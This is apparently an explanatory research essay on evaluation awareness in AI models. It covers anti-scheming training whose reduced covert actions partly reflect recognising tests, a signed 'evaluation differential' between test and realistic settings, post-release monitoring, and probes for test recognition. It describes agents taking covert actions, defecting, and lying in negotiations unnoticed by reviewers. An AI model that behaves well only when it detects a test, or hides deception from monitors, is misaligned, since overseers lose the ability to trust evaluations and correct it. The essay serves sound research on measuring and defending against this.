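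The training might have made the models more honest, or better at recognising tests and behaving well in them. More held-out evaluations couldn't have settled which, because each would have been another test, so the researchers intervened on the models' reasoning instead. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026) report in *The Evaluation Differential* that covert actions rose when the researchers suppressed reasoning about being tested and fell when they introduced it. Vishwarupe and colleagues conclude that the improvement came at least partly from awareness of being tested, so the low rate of covert actions in tests can't establish a similar reduction in real use.

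In an invented example, a model takes covert actions in 40% of tests before training, 4% after training, and 14% after training when researchers suppress any reasoning about tests. If suppression would not have changed the 40% rate, 26 of the 36 percentage points of improvement remain without that reasoning and 10 depend on it. Some of the 26 could still come from recognition that the model never writes down, which editing its written reasoning might not remove.

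### New families and cases from real use

If a tester draws new families of games after the developer has frozen the agent, a clean record on them can't be the result of the developer tuning the agent on those families or choosing it for its scores on them. But the agent may still recognise the new games as tests. The anti-scheming study shows that an improvement can carry over to new evaluations because the model recognises those as tests too.

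Tests built from real use weaken a different step of the argument, the assumption that the agent can tell tests from use. But if the agent has to continue a recorded conversation, the earlier turns may still come from another model. Li and colleagues replaced up to the last nine messages in real conversations with new ones from the model under test. The model that wrote the original messages still accounted for 8% to 11% of the variance in how test-like the edited conversations seemed, and this share did not clearly decline as they replaced more messages. They recommend using conversations from the same model family. For a new agent, those would have to come from its predecessors, and people may soon use the new agent for things they never asked of the old ones.

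### Measuring the difference

Testers usually assume that a score in tests carries over to use. They can partly check this by running the same games in two versions, one that looks like a test and one that looks like ordinary use. Vishwarupe and colleagues call the gap the evaluation differential:

ED = P_test − P_use,

where each P is the average score for the behaviour in that kind of context.

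Suppose the developer's agent defects in 2% of games with a printed payoff table. The tester then puts the same incentives into an email exchange between two suppliers, and the agent defects in 9% of those games. The differential is −7 percentage points, with a standard error of about 2.3 points if the tester runs 200 games of each version. Vishwarupe and colleagues classify claims by what remains of them after such a result. For this agent:

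| Original claim | What remains |
|---|---|
| The agent can cooperate in such games | Still supported, under the conditions tested |
| It defects in about 2% of games in use | Weakened, because the realistic version gave 9% |
| It defects in at most 5% of games in use | Reversed, if use resembles the realistic version |

If nobody can build a realistic version of a game, perhaps because the game exists only as a test, testers cannot tell whether the claim about use is true.

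The tester has to report the cooperation rates in tests and in realistic games separately. An agent that always cooperates in tests and never in realistic games has the same 50% average as one that cooperates half the time in both, but the differential is 100 points for the first agent and 0 for the second. The differential should also keep its sign, which shows whether the agent behaves better or worse in tests. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) proposes a similar measure but loses this information by taking the absolute value. It also proposes a useful control, measuring the gap on harmless prompts, where it should be close to zero.

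To find out what causes the gap, Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest removing cues one at a time. This can miss interactions, as it can with other features of a game. An agent might recognise a test from either the payoff table or the name "prisoner's dilemma", in which case removing only one would change nothing. A factorial design would detect this because it also tests the agent with both cues removed.

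The gap may not come from awareness, since the agent might misunderstand the incentives in the emails. The realistic version is also still a test, and the agent may recognise it as one. Vishwarupe and colleagues recommend asking independent people to guess which version each example comes from, but an agent may notice cues that people miss. If it recognises both versions as tests, the differential could be zero even if its behaviour in real use is much worse.

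### Monitoring after release

If an agent is monitored after release, testers no longer have to assume that nobody sees what it does in real use. Monitoring can expose an agent that behaved well in every test, but only after the agent has had a chance to do harm. Reviewers may also miss a defection, because a negotiation in which the agent lied about a competing offer may look normal in the transcript.

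Reviewing every game, or choosing which games to review at random after they end, makes it harder for an agent to treat the reviewed games as tests. Vishwarupe and colleagues include monitoring among several measures that reduce the difference between tests and use but do not eliminate it.

### Evidence from inside the model

An agent that behaves well in both tests and real use can produce the same test record as one that behaves well only in tests. Because the two must differ internally, evidence about their internal activity could distinguish them when their test behaviour can't. Vishwarupe and colleagues report results from Anthropic's Natural Language Autoencoder, which translates a model's internal activity into text. The text contained signs that the model recognised a test in about 26% of problems from a coding benchmark and 16% of cases in a test for destructive coding, compared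 with under 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share. Anthropic didn't measure how the model behaved in matched real use, so these figures are evidence of recognition but not of its effect on behaviour.

Methods of this kind are hard to check because nobody knows for certain which prompts a model has recognised as tests. Donnelly and colleagues addressed this by training the model Qwen3.5-27B to print the symbol § whenever it recognised a test, without mentioning the test in words. With a system prompt that reminded it of its trained identity, the model printed the symbol for nearly all questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but for only 5% of harmful requests from a safety benchmark. It also printed the symbol in 15% of real conversations. The model therefore seems to print the symbol mainly when a prompt looks like an exam question.

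The researchers then tried to predict the symbol from internal activity before the model printed it, using ten probes and two other methods. None was reliable, including a probe that followed the same recipe as Heidari and colleagues' probe. A probe can thus separate test prompts from real ones on average and still fail to show whether a model recognised a particular game as a test.

In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) argue that most interpretability methods search for concepts people can already name, while a model may rely on distinctions that have no adequate human equivalent. They present this as a possibility and don't measure how common such distinctions are. An agent could respond to some regularity in test prompts without representing anything people would call "being tested". A probe for that concept could then find nothing, even though the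 agent behaves differently in tests.
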